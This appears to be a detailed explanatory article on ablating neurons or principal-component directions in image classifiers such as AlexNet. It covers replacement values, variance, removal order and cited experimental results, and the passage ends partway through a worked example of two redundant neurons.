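# Removing Directions or Single Neurons from a Vision Network to Measure What Its Accuracy Depends On

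## Neurons, directions and what their removal measures

Ablation means removing part of a trained neural network and measuring how its performance changes. In an image classifier, which sorts pictures into classes such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine", the part can be a single neuron or a direction, which combines the activity of many neurons. Researchers remove neurons or directions one after another and record how accuracy falls. They compare the two because interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, has often done so neuron by neuron, and some researchers think neurons are the wrong parts to study. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, made this comparison on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that is small by present standards.

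### From an image to a point in a space

A digital picture has three numbers for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. A network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a set of weights, adds up the results and, in most image classifiers, replaces a negative total with zero. The final number is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, and nobody assigns a task to any individual neuron.

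Many of AlexNet's layers are convolutional, meaning they run the same set of detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on displaying a network's inner workings, describes the output of such a layer as a cube of numbers. Two dimensions of the cube are the horizontal and vertical positions in the image, and the third is the list of detectors. One detector's activations over all positions form a channel, or feature map. A channel that responds to floppy ears has high activations wherever the image shows a floppy ear and low activations elsewhere.

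In the cube picture, a neuron is one cell, meaning one detector at one position. But ablation experiments usually switch off a detector at every position at once, so they count a whole channel as one unit, and "neuron" has that meaning below. The two meanings are the same in a fully connected layer, where detectors have no positions.

For one picture, the activations of all the neurons in a layer (at one position, if the layer is convolutional) form a list of numbers. A layer of 256 neurons gives 256 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on graph paper and three fix a point in a room, these 256 numbers fix a point in a space with one axis per neuron, called activation space. In a network like AlexNet, where each layer feeds only the next, the later layers receive only these points, so they cannot recover any difference between two pictures that is missing from the points.

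### Directions, variance and principal components

A direction in activation space is an arrow of length one. Moving along the axis of neuron 7 changes only the activation of neuron 7, so every neuron is also a direction. Most directions lie between the axes, and moving along one of them changes many neurons in fixed proportions. For example, the activation of neuron 7 might go up, that of neuron 12 up half as much, and that of neuron 90 down a little. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on reading algorithms out of a network's weights, defines a direction as a linear combination, or weighted sum, of neurons. If the activations at a point are a₁, a₂, … and the arrow's components are v₁, v₂, …, the point's position along the arrow is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … .

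A basis is a smallest set of directions that together can describe every point in a space. The neurons form one basis. Rotating all the axes together gives another, just as a surveyor can locate a house by its distance north and east of a landmark or by its distance north-east and south-east. Both descriptions contain the same information, and choosing between them does not change the network, but it does change which directions a researcher can remove one at a time.

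Researchers often choose a basis by variance, the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. A neuron with the same activation for every picture has zero variance. A small invented example has two neurons and four pictures:

| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Dog 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Car 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Car 2 | 1 | 2 |

Plotted on a graph, the four points form a narrow diagonal cloud, because the two neurons rise and fall together. Each neuron has a variance of 2.5, for a total of 5. The variance is 4.5 along the diagonal, where A and B grow equally, and 0.5 at right angles to it. The diagonal is the first principal component, the direction along which the points vary most. The second principal component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first. In a larger space, each later component is chosen the same way, at right angles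 to all the earlier ones, until no directions remain. Explained variance is the share of the total variance that lies along a direction, which here is 90% for the first principal component and 50% for either neuron.

Variance measures how widely the activations spread along a direction, not whether the network's output depends on that direction. Ablation can test for that dependence.

### Accuracy and ablation

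These classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used a version with 1,000 categories, 1.2 million training images and 50 test images per category. For each image, the network produces one score per category. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose highest-scoring category is correct, so random guessing scores about 0.1%. Some papers instead report top-5 accuracy, a more lenient measure that counts an image as correct if the right category is among the five highest scores. A fall in top-1 accuracy is not comparable with a fall in top-5 accuracy.

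Ablating a neuron or direction means replacing its activity with a fixed or uninformative value, so that the activity no longer depends on the input (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*). In the basic version of the experiment, the rest of the network gets no further training.

Suppose a later layer adds A and B from the table and labels a picture "dog" when the sum is above 6. The sums are 9 and 9 for the dogs and 3 and 3 for the cars, so accuracy is 100%. Fixing neuron A at its average of 3 changes the sums to 7, 8, 4 and 5, and every label is still correct. Fixing neuron B instead also leaves every label correct. But fixing the position along the diagonal at its average makes all four sums 6, so the classifier labels nothing a dog and gets half the pictures wrong.

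The individual effect of a neuron or direction is the change in accuracy when only that neuron or direction is removed. In this example, it is zero for each neuron, a loss of 50 percentage points for the first principal component and zero for the second. A cumulative ablation curve plots accuracy against the number of neurons or directions removed. Removing neuron A and then B gives accuracies of 100%, 100% and 50% after zero, one and two removals. Removing the principal components in order of variance gives 100%, 50% and 50%. Both curves start and end at the same accuracy, but the curve for the principal components drops one removal earlier.

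The term "ablation study" also has a more common use in machine learning, in which developers remove a module from a new system to justify including it in the design. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes that use from the one discussed here. In pruning, engineers remove neurons to make a network smaller and faster, so they look for the neurons whose removal reduces performance least.

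Ablating part of a network to learn what it does resembles a lesion study in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from what a person or animal can no longer do after the region is damaged. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of the patient H.M., who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Neuroscientists concluded that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring memories. Meyes and colleagues borrowed their method from lesion studies, arguing that neuroscience had decades of practice with large neural systems.

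The effects of damage are in one respect easier to study in a network than in a person. A person with a brain lesion may have had small strokes or other impairments beforehand, which can make it harder to tell what the lesion caused. With a network, an experimenter can run the intact and damaged copies on the same images.

### Localised and distributed encoding

If a layer's activations carry the information that a picture contains a dog, the encoding is localised when one neuron or a few carry it, and distributed when a pattern across many neurons carries it and no single neuron is enough to tell. These are two ends of a scale, and a network could encode different information at different points on it, for example curves near one end and dog breeds near the other.

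The case for localised encoding starts with studies of individual neurons. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and found neurons that respond to curved lines of a particular orientation. As a picture that excites one of these curve detectors is rotated, that detector's activation falls and the activation of the detector for the next orientation rises. They also set a curve detector's weights by hand, following their account of how it works, and it behaved much like the original. Deeper in the same network, they found a neuron that responds to dog heads at any angle. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) reports that neurons for recognisable things often appear in networks that were never explicitly trained to detect them.

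*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) traces the early interest in single artificial neurons to brain research on "grandmother cells" and "Jennifer Aniston neurons", which seem to respond to one person. There is also a mechanical reason to expect neurons to be special. The step that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are not an arbitrary choice.

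Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle shared feature that could explain this and found none. The neuron responds to both whiskers and shiny bonnets. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that the inputs that activate a neuron weakly are often very different from those that activate it strongly, so even a simple label may be accurate only for strong activations.

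A layer can have polysemantic neurons without having a distributed code. It could in principle represent "cat" with a single neuron that also responds to cars, and the information about cats would still sit in one place. But the next layer cannot separate cats from cars using that neuron's high activation alone. It needs other neurons to do so, and the information "cat, not car" then lies in the combination. Olah and colleagues suggest that networks spread features over many neurons to represent more features than they have neurons, which they call superposition. Superposition is also why Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compare learned directions with neurons in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

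Ablation experiments in the 1980s found that damaging a network tends to lower its performance gradually rather than suddenly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this finding, known as graceful degradation, as one of the key results of early ablation work.

Observations have not settled whether neurons or directions are the better units of analysis. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that activate chosen parts of a network, compared neurons with random directions in activation space. Random directions often seemed interpretable too, but less often than neurons did, which is some evidence that neurons are special. The article also shows the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and concludes that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

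### The question measured and the question asked

Ablation measures only how far accuracy on a given set of test images falls when a particular neuron or direction is removed. Because it intervenes on the network, it has an advantage over even extensive observation of which neurons activate for which images. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, says ablation measures the causal importance of components, as distinct from the causal relationships between them.

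The change in accuracy after a removal does not reliably show what a layer represents or where, which is what many readers want to know. In the two-neuron classifier, neuron A separates dogs from cars perfectly and feeds directly into the output, yet fixing it at its average leaves accuracy unchanged, because B does the same job. Accuracy can also fall without any loss of information about dogs. If A is set to zero instead, the four sums become 4, 5, 1 and 2. None is above 6, so the classifier labels every picture "not a dog" and accuracy halves. This shift in the total causes the fall, even though B still separates the dogs from the cars as well as before.

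Lesion research has a similar problem. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* reports that deficits often fail to map onto single brain regions, and that damage outside the hippocampus can also cause amnesia. The memory loss after H.M.'s surgery showed that the region removed mattered for memory, but could not rule out that memory depended on other regions too.

Papers on ablation switch between the two questions, sometimes within a paragraph. Dey and colleagues use the fall in accuracy as one measure of completeness, their word for how fully an explanation accounts for what the network does. They judge neurons a poor basis for AlexNet because its representations are distributed. This answer to the broad question rests partly on an answer to the narrow one.

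## Fitting the directions and removing them from a layer

Every direction belongs to one layer's activation space, so the experimenter begins by choosing a layer. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and Dey and colleagues ran the procedure separately for each. Fitting the directions requires only images. The experimenter uses the labels at the end, to count the altered network's correct answers on test images.

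### Before or after the nonlinearity

Most layers end with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative totals with zero. An experimenter can sample and alter the activations before or after the ReLU. The AlexNet comparison sampled them before it.

Removing a direction after the ReLU can produce negative values, which the next layer never received in training. Removing it before the ReLU avoids this, but the ReLU can then move the altered point along the direction again. Suppose removing the diagonal direction leaves one picture at (1, −1) and another at (0, 0), both at position 0 along the diagonal. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), whose position along the diagonal is about 0.7, and leaves (0, 0) unchanged. The ReLU cannot bring back the lost information, because its output depends only on the altered points, but the next layer still receives activations that vary along the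 diagonal.

Replacing a single neuron's activation with zero has the same effect before or after the ReLU, because a ReLU turns zero into zero. Replacing it with its mean can have different effects in the two places, so "setting a neuron to its mean" can describe two different experiments. For example, if a neuron's values before the ReLU are −3, −1, −1 and 1, their mean is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. After the ReLU, the values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their mean is 0.25.

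Some researchers edit the weights instead. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) switched a unit off by setting its weights and bias (the constant it adds to its total) to zero. In a plain ReLU layer, this has the same effect as replacing the activation with zero. Morcos and colleagues changed the activations as the network ran, which works equally well for neurons and directions.

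### Sampling the activations

A convolutional layer produces one activation vector for each position in each image. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels and 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so a million images would give 169 million vectors, or about 173 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping one vector per image reduces this to about one gigabyte.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) developed a method of this kind on InceptionV1 in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They passed a million randomly chosen ImageNet images through the network up to the layer of interest and kept the vector at one random position for each image. Always taking the central position would have favoured whatever photographs tend to have in the middle. They also excluded the outermost ring of positions, where the border of the image distorts the activations. They thought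 far fewer than a million images would probably be enough. The AlexNet study also took one vector per image.

Fitting all of a layer's principal components takes more images than the layer has neurons, because a sample of n vectors, one per image, can vary along at most n − 1 directions. AlexNet's first fully connected layer has 4,096 neurons, so it needs at least 4,097 images. In practice it needs many more, because a small sample gives poor estimates of the directions with little variance.

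This recipe treats different positions as examples of the same 256 channels. *Frivolous Units* (2019), a study of redundancy in wide networks, did the same in its principal component analysis because shifting an image can produce the same activity at another position of the same channel, and because treating each position as a separate neuron would make the computation too large. Its ablation experiments, however, did treat each position as a separate unit, so the number of units removed in them is not comparable with a number of channels or principal components.

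It is sensible to fit the directions and the mean on training images and measure accuracy on other images. Otherwise the directions with the least variance may partly reflect chance patterns in the test set.

### Centring and computing the components

The mean vector m contains each neuron's average activation over the sample. Centring means subtracting m from every sampled vector, which moves the middle of the cloud of points to zero. The experimenter then computes the covariance matrix

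C = average of (a − m)(a − m)ᵀ,

where a is a sampled activation vector, written as a column, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. C is a square table with one row and one column per neuron. Its diagonal entries are the neurons' variances. The other entries are covariances, which are positive when two neurons tend to rise and fall together and zero when they have no linear relationship.

For any direction v, the variance of the points along v is vᵀCv. The first principal component is the v that makes this number largest. At that maximum, Cv must point along v itself. If it had a part at right angles to v, tilting v slightly towards that part would increase the variance. So the principal component satisfies

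Cv = λv

for some number λ. A vector with this property is an eigenvector of C, and λ is its eigenvalue. Because v has length one, vᵀCv = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along the component. Standard software returns all the eigenvectors at once, and sorting them by eigenvalue gives the principal components in order.

If two neurons each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the covariance matrix C has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (1.9, 1.9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1). These two vectors are therefore eigenvectors of C, and the variances along them are 1.9 and 0.1. The total variance is 2 in either basis. Each neuron explains 50% of it, while the first principal component explains 95% and the second 5%. If the covariance were zero, every direction would explain 50%, and the principal components would have no advantage over the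 neurons.

Leaving out the centring step can give a very different leading direction. Suppose these two neurons have mean activations of 5 and 1. Without centring, the leading direction lies about 13 degrees from the first neuron's axis. That is close to the direction of the mean, at 11 degrees, and far from the true first principal component, at 45 degrees. The uncentred direction mostly reflects the mean activations rather than the variation around them, which the experimenter wanted to measure. This matters a great deal after a ReLU, because all the activations are zero or positive and their mean can be far from zero.

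The principal components also depend on the scale of each neuron's activations. In a ReLU network, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it multiplies that neuron's variance by 100 and pulls the first principal component towards that neuron's axis. An experimenter can avoid this by dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) before fitting. Doing so gives a nearly inactive neuron as much weight as a very active one, however, and either choice is defensible.

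### The variance guarantee

The top k principal components always explain at least as much variance as any k neurons. For one neuron, this follows from the definition, because the first component is the direction with the most variance and the neuron's axis is one of the possible directions. For several neurons, the argument takes one more step.

A neuron's variance is a weighted sum of the variances of the principal components. The weights are the squared coordinates of the neuron's axis along the components, and they add up to 1. In the example, each neuron's axis lies halfway between the diagonals, so its variance is ½ × 1.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 1. Adding the variances of k different neurons gives each component a total weight between 0 and 1, and these totals add up to k. The sum is largest when the k components with the most variance each have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, so k neurons can't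 explain more variance than the top k components.

The guarantee holds for the sample used to fit the components, but small departures are possible on new images. It also affects how to read one of the two measures of completeness that Dey and colleagues use. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, they needed 42 principal components, or the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance, to explain 80% of the variance. The neurons were certain in advance to do no better than the components, so only the size of the gap is a finding about AlexNet. It shows that the layer's neurons are strongly correlated.

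No similar guarantee holds for accuracy. The direction that separates two breeds of dog can have little variance, and a direction with a lot of variance can track the picture's brightness without affecting its label.

### The removal formulas

To remove k directions, the experimenter puts them side by side as the columns of a table V. The directions must be orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to one another. Neurons and principal components both qualify. Then Vᵀa is a list of the point's positions along the k directions, and VVᵀa is the part of the point that lies along them. Writing I for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, zero replacement subtracts that part:

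a′ = (I − VVᵀ)a.

Mean replacement does the same to the point's deviation from the mean and then adds the mean back:

a′ = m + (I − VVᵀ)(a − m).

Zero replacement moves every image to position 0 along the removed directions, and mean replacement moves every image to the average position. Neither changes positions along directions at right angles to the removed ones. If V contains a single neuron's axis, the formulas set that neuron to zero or to its mean, so the same code can remove neurons and principal components.

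In a convolutional layer, the experimenter applies the formula to the vector at every position. Altering only some positions would leave the same kind of information intact at the others.

The two formulas can give very different results, for example in a layer after its ReLU with a = (3, 1), m = (2, 2) and v = (1, 1)/√2, the diagonal.

- For zero replacement, the part of a along the diagonal is (2, 2), and subtracting it gives (1, −1). No picture can produce this point, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.
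- For mean replacement, the deviation a − m is (1, −1), which is at right angles to the diagonal. There is nothing to subtract, so a′ = (3, 1), the original point.

The picture's value along the diagonal was already average, so setting that value to the average changes nothing, but setting it to zero moved the picture a long way.

Mean replacement can also produce impossible points. For example, a = (6, 0) deviates from the mean by (4, −2). The part of this deviation along the diagonal is (1, 1), and removing it from a gives (5, −1). The problem is less frequent and usually smaller because mean replacement moves points towards the middle of the cloud along the removed direction.

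Removing a neuron after a ReLU never produces negative activations, because its activation is replaced with zero or with its mean, which can't be negative, and the other neurons keep their values. Removing a principal component after a ReLU can produce negative activations, and these might cause some of the extra damage found when comparing principal components with neurons. Working before the ReLU avoids this problem, because the ReLU sets any negative values to zero before the next layer receives them.

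Many programs subtract the mean before reporting a point's positions along the principal components. A position near zero along a component then stands for the mean activation vector, as Dey and colleagues note in their 2020 paper. Setting a component to zero in such a program is mean replacement, whereas setting a neuron's raw activation to zero is zero replacement. An experimenter who compares the two has changed both the basis and the replacement value, and cannot tell which one caused a difference in accuracy.

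Removing every direction gives the same network in either basis, as long as the replacement value is the same. Every vector becomes zero under zero replacement, or m under mean replacement. AlexNet then produces the same scores for every picture, so its top-1 accuracy is exactly 0.1% on a test set with equal numbers of images in 1,000 categories. Checking for this result is a useful test of the code, as is checking that removing no directions leaves the original accuracy unchanged.

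### What to put in place of the removed activity

Zero and the mean are two choices among many. A single formula covers them all:

a′ = (I − VVᵀ)a + Vc,

where c lists the new positions along the removed directions.

| Replacement | New positions c | Same for every image? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Yes |
| Mean | Vᵀm | Yes |
| Resampled | Vᵀb, where b is the activation vector of another, randomly chosen image | No |
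| Optimised | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | Yes |

In each case, c contains no information about the picture the network is classifying. Adding random noise to the original activity is different because some of the information survives.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the choice of method can matter even though all four discard the same information. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the harm caused by the new value itself, which can make later layers respond as if to a different picture or can form a combination with the unchanged activations that never occurred in training. Researchers who want to know how much a component matters need to measure the deletion effect.

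In the two-neuron dog classifier, which outputs "dog" when A + B is above 6, setting A to zero halved the accuracy, while setting it to its mean did not reduce it. Any constant above 2 and up to 4 keeps all four labels correct. The deletion effect on accuracy is therefore zero, and the whole loss from setting A to zero is spoofing.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation searches for the constant that gives the lowest average loss when it replaces the component. Loss measures error, taking into account how confident the network was. Here it compares the altered network's output with the intact network's output, not with the true labels. Let g(c) be the average loss when the constant is c. Zero and mean replacement each have the loss g(c) for one particular c. The loss from resampling is the average of g(c) over many values of c, which cannot be below the minimum. So no method that discards all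 the information in the component can have a lower loss than the best constant, and any excess over that loss must be spoofing. The best constant may still cause some spoofing, since every available value might carry some misleading information.

They tested this on GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, by removing attention heads and other blocks one at a time while the model worked out which of two people in a sentence received something. For the median component, the rise in loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the rise under zero replacement, 33.0% of the rise under mean replacement and 17.7% of the rise under resampling. They attribute most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods to spoofing. The choice of method also affected how components ranked. They compared each method's ranking with that from a more careful intervention, which swaps only the names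 in the sentence and is possible only for specially constructed tasks. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean replacement and 0.590 for zero replacement.

To find the best constant, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the method also used to train the network's weights. In a cumulative experiment, the best constants for ten directions removed together may differ from the best constants for each removed alone, so the experimenter has to repeat the search after every removal. Top-1 accuracy changes in jumps and cannot guide gradient descent, so the search has to minimise a smoother loss, and the constant with the lowest loss may not give the highest accuracy.

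The mean is the best constant to substitute for a removed component if everything after that component is linear and the experimenter measures error as the squared distance between the original and altered outputs. This applies to the class scores when the experimenter removes directions from the input to AlexNet's last layer, because the scores are weighted sums of that input. For earlier layers, nonlinear steps follow the removed component, so the result no longer holds.

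#### Evidence on zero and mean replacement

Setting individual channels to zero can do less damage than setting them to their means. Morcos and colleagues found that it did significantly less damage when they removed growing numbers of channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, so they used zero in all their other experiments. A likely reason is that many channels are zero for most images after a ReLU. Suppose a channel has an activation of 0 for nine images out of ten and 10 for the tenth. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Morcos and colleagues also averaged each position in the feature map separately, so the replacement was a blurred pattern that probably resembled no real feature map.

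A 2026 study of vision transformers found the opposite by a wide margin. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and carries a list of numbers for each patch, called a token, through its layers. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are vision transformers trained without labels. DINOv3 and one version of DINOv2 have four extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no part of the image and hold information about the whole image. Earlier studies of registers had set them to zero without comparing the result with more realistic replacements.

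Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, measured large losses when they set the registers to zero. On its own, that result would suggest that the registers' contents are indispensable, so they repeated the experiment with three other replacements. They used

- the registers' average activations in each layer, over 5,000 ImageNet images;
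- random noise with the same mean and variance as the real activations;
- the real register activations of other images in the same batch, shuffled separately at each layer.

They replaced the registers after every block of the network without changing its weights. For classification, they trained a single linear layer on the network's output to choose among 1,000 ImageNet categories. For segmentation, they trained a similar layer to assign each patch to a type of object, then scored the overlap between the predicted and true regions. The table gives the results for the smaller models as percentages.

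| Register activations | DINOv2 classification | DINOv3 classification | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv3 segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Zero | 48.4 | 25.4 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 62.1 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| Shuffled | 67.8 | 62.0 | 71.2 | 78.6 |

Replacing register activity with zeros lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 percentage points, while the three alternatives did not lower it. Versions of both models with about four times as many parameters showed the same pattern. In the larger DINOv3, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 36.8% with zeros and was 73.4% with each alternative. The networks' accuracy depended on having something that resembled register activity, but not on the contents belonging to the particular image.

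Parodi and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Setting four random patch tokens to zero lowered the smaller models' accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so the damage was specific to the registers. Estimating the mean from 100 images instead of 5,000 changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. The alternatives to zeroing did change the patch features, though very little in DINOv3. The cosine similarity between the changed and original features, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was about 0.95 to 0.96 in DINOv2 and 0.998 to 0.999 in DINOv3, compared with about 0.6 in both after zeroing. Mean replacement also doesn't hide every kind of dependence. When they applied it to the token that summarises the image for classification, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of guessing.

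These results show that a loss of more than 30 points can come almost entirely from the replacement value. They do not show that zero is a bad value for one channel of AlexNet, because the tests replaced whole tokens of 384 or 768 numbers at every layer and used only fixed features with simple classifiers on top.

Replacing activations with zero or with their mean can also work equally well. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed random neurons from the attention layers of ViT-B/16, another vision transformer. These neurons have no ReLU, and most have activations spread evenly around zero, so their means are also close to zero. With half of them removed, top-1 accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images fell from 80.32% to 48.65% with both replacements. Replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value gave 47.72%, which differs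 from 48.65% by much less than the variation between runs.

Resampling gave 39.29% in that experiment, but the replacement activations came from images of random pixels. The shuffling in the register study used real photographs and did almost no harm. An experimenter who resamples should therefore use images of the same kind as the test images, and repeat the draw several times because the result depends on chance. Even with suitable images, resampling can insert misleading information. Li and Janson describe a classifier that relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should ideally give each label a probability of one half. Inserting the component's activity from the other input instead makes it certain of the wrong answer.

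A replacement does less harm when it is close to values that the later layers often receive. This explanation fits all the findings on zero and the mean, even though they look contradictory. Later layers often receive values near zero from a channel that is usually inactive or from an attention neuron whose activations centre on zero, but not from a register.

#### Choosing a value for neurons and principal components

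These measurements all concern neurons, channels or larger parts of a network. For principal components, the main reason to use the mean is geometric. After a ReLU, the activations can lie far from zero along the first principal component, so a position of zero would be typical only of an image that left most of the layer inactive. Moving every image there is like setting the registers to zero. The mean is at least in the middle of the activations.

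Training with dropout can also make zero a suitable replacement value for single neurons, though not for principal components. AlexNet's fully connected layers were trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step. Li and Janson point out that the later layers of such a network learn to treat a zero as a missing value, so replacing a neuron's output with zero measures deletion fairly accurately. Dropout doesn't remove individual principal components, so the network doesn't learn to treat a zero along a component as missing. Li and Janson also expect dropout to make a network more redundant, because the network is trained to work with some neurons missing. That would reduce the damage from removing a few neurons, whatever the replacement value.

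A fair comparison uses the same replacement method for both bases and repeats the experiment with at least one other method. Parodi and colleagues recommend adding mean replacement or shuffling to any experiment that uses zeros. If removing principal components lowers accuracy more than removing neurons under zero replacement, but not under mean replacement or shuffling, the difference is due more to the zeros than to the components.

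### Directions that overlap or outnumber the neurons

Principal components have to be at right angles to one another, but the meaningful directions in a layer may not be. In 2020, Dey and colleagues tested this with an artificial layer of 28 stripe-detecting filters, built to differ in three ways: the spacing of the stripes, their orientation, and which side of an edge is dark. Principal component analysis recovered the spacing and the dark side but not the orientation. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions and does not require right angles, recovered all three. They suggest that principal component analysis missed the orientation because of its right-angle requirement. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one small example and they judged success by looking at generated images.

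Two other methods also allow directions that are not at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, with no negative numbers in the weights or the directions. It recovered none of the three properties in the stripe test. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large set, which often contains many more directions than the layer has neurons.

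The formulas above fail for directions that overlap. Take d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (1, 1)/√2, which are 45 degrees apart, and put them in a table D. For a = (1, 0), the part to subtract would be DDᵀa = (1.5, 0.5), which is larger than a itself, because the formula counts the overlap twice. The correct formula for removing all movement along a set of directions is

a′ = (I − D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ)a,

where the inverse in the middle corrects for the overlap. It works as long as none of the directions is a combination of the others. Removing the directions one at a time with the simple formula is not a substitute. If a = (0, 1), removing d₁ changes nothing, and removing d₂ then gives (−0.5, 0.5), which has moved along d₁ again.

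When directions overlap, "removing a direction" can also mean two different things. The point (2, 1) is the sum of 1 × d₁ and √2 × d₂. Setting the position along d₁ to zero gives (0, 1), while subtracting only the 1 × d₁ term gives (1, 1). The results differ because d₂ is not perpendicular to d₁, so the d₂ term also contributes to the position along d₁. For neurons and principal components, the two operations are identical.

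Shares of variance can no longer be added either. In the example with a covariance of 0.9, the variance is 1 along d₁ and 1.9 along d₂, but the total is only 2, so the two shares sum to 145%. To compare such a set with principal components, an experimenter can measure how well the chosen directions together rebuild the original activations.

When the directions outnumber the neurons, taking away all movement along them quickly becomes useless. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and a sparse autoencoder has learned 16,384 directions. Removing any 4,096 of them that are not combinations of one another leaves every image at the same point, even though the experimenter has not yet touched the other 12,288. So the experimenter normally subtracts amounts instead:

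a′ = a − (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the amounts that the autoencoder assigns to the directions to be removed. Zero is a natural replacement for these amounts, since most of them are zero for any given image. Setting a direction to its mean amount would make it slightly active in every picture. But many different sets of amounts can add up to the same point, so the result depends on how the autoencoder divides the activity among its directions, as well as on the network under study.

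The sum also rebuilds the activations only approximately, so the experimenter has to decide whether to keep the error. Discarding it lowers accuracy before any directions are removed, while keeping it preserves some information about the picture even after all of them are removed, so accuracy may never fall to chance.

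## Choosing the order of removal and drawing the accuracy curve

A cumulative accuracy curve depends heavily on the order in which directions or neurons are removed. Inception-v3, an image classifier, has 17,216 filters, each producing one channel. Ghorbani and Zou found in *Neuron Shapley* (2020) that removing 20 random filters left its ImageNet accuracy unchanged, while removing 20 carefully chosen ones cut it from 74% to 8%. Comparing neurons with principal components therefore requires the same ordering rule for both.

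### Orders and what they can test

Dey and colleagues ordered AlexNet's neurons and principal components by variance, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. Removing the highest-variance directions first tests whether the network depends on the directions along which its activations vary most, while removing the lowest first tests how much of the layer the network can do without. Ten removals before its end, the lowest-first curve also shows the network's accuracy with only the ten highest-variance directions left.

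With mean replacement, a removal moves the points by an average squared distance equal to the variance removed. Removing the top principal components therefore always disturbs the layer at least as much as removing the same number of neurons. The experimenter can also plot accuracy against the share of variance removed to see how much this explains a steeper curve.

A random order provides a baseline. If removing the highest-variance neurons first does no more damage than removing neurons at random, variance is a poor guide to which neurons the network's accuracy depends on. A single random order might start with an unusually important neuron, so Morcos and colleagues used ten random orders and plotted the spread across them.

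Ordering by individual effect takes more work, because the experimenter has to test every neuron or direction separately before sorting them by the fall in accuracy. Engineers who prune networks call such a ranking an oracle, because it directly measures the effects that faster methods estimate. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) distinguished an oracle that uses the signed change in loss from one that uses its absolute size. The signed version ranks channels whose removal improves the network as the least important, while the absolute version can rank them high. The signed change makes more sense for finding out what accuracy depends on.

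In a greedy search, the experimenter removes the neuron with the largest individual effect, tests each remaining neuron in the damaged network, removes the one that now matters most, and repeats. Pruning usually removes the least important neurons first instead. *Convolutional Neural Network Pruning to Accelerate Membrane Segmentation in Electron Microscopy* (2018) describes discarding, at each step, the feature whose loss would raise the network's error least. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* used a greedy search for one class at a time.

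A greedy search may miss the most damaging set of a given size, but there are too many sets to test them all. Molchanov and colleagues point out that VGG-16, another image classifier, has 4,224 feature maps and therefore 2⁴²²⁴ possible sets.

### Two neurons that do the same job

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, s, which is +1 for every picture of one class and −1 for every picture of the other. The classes are equally common, so each neuron's mean activation is zero, and replacing an activation with zero is the same as replacing it with its mean. A later layer adds the two activations, and the sign of the sum, 2s, determines the predicted class.

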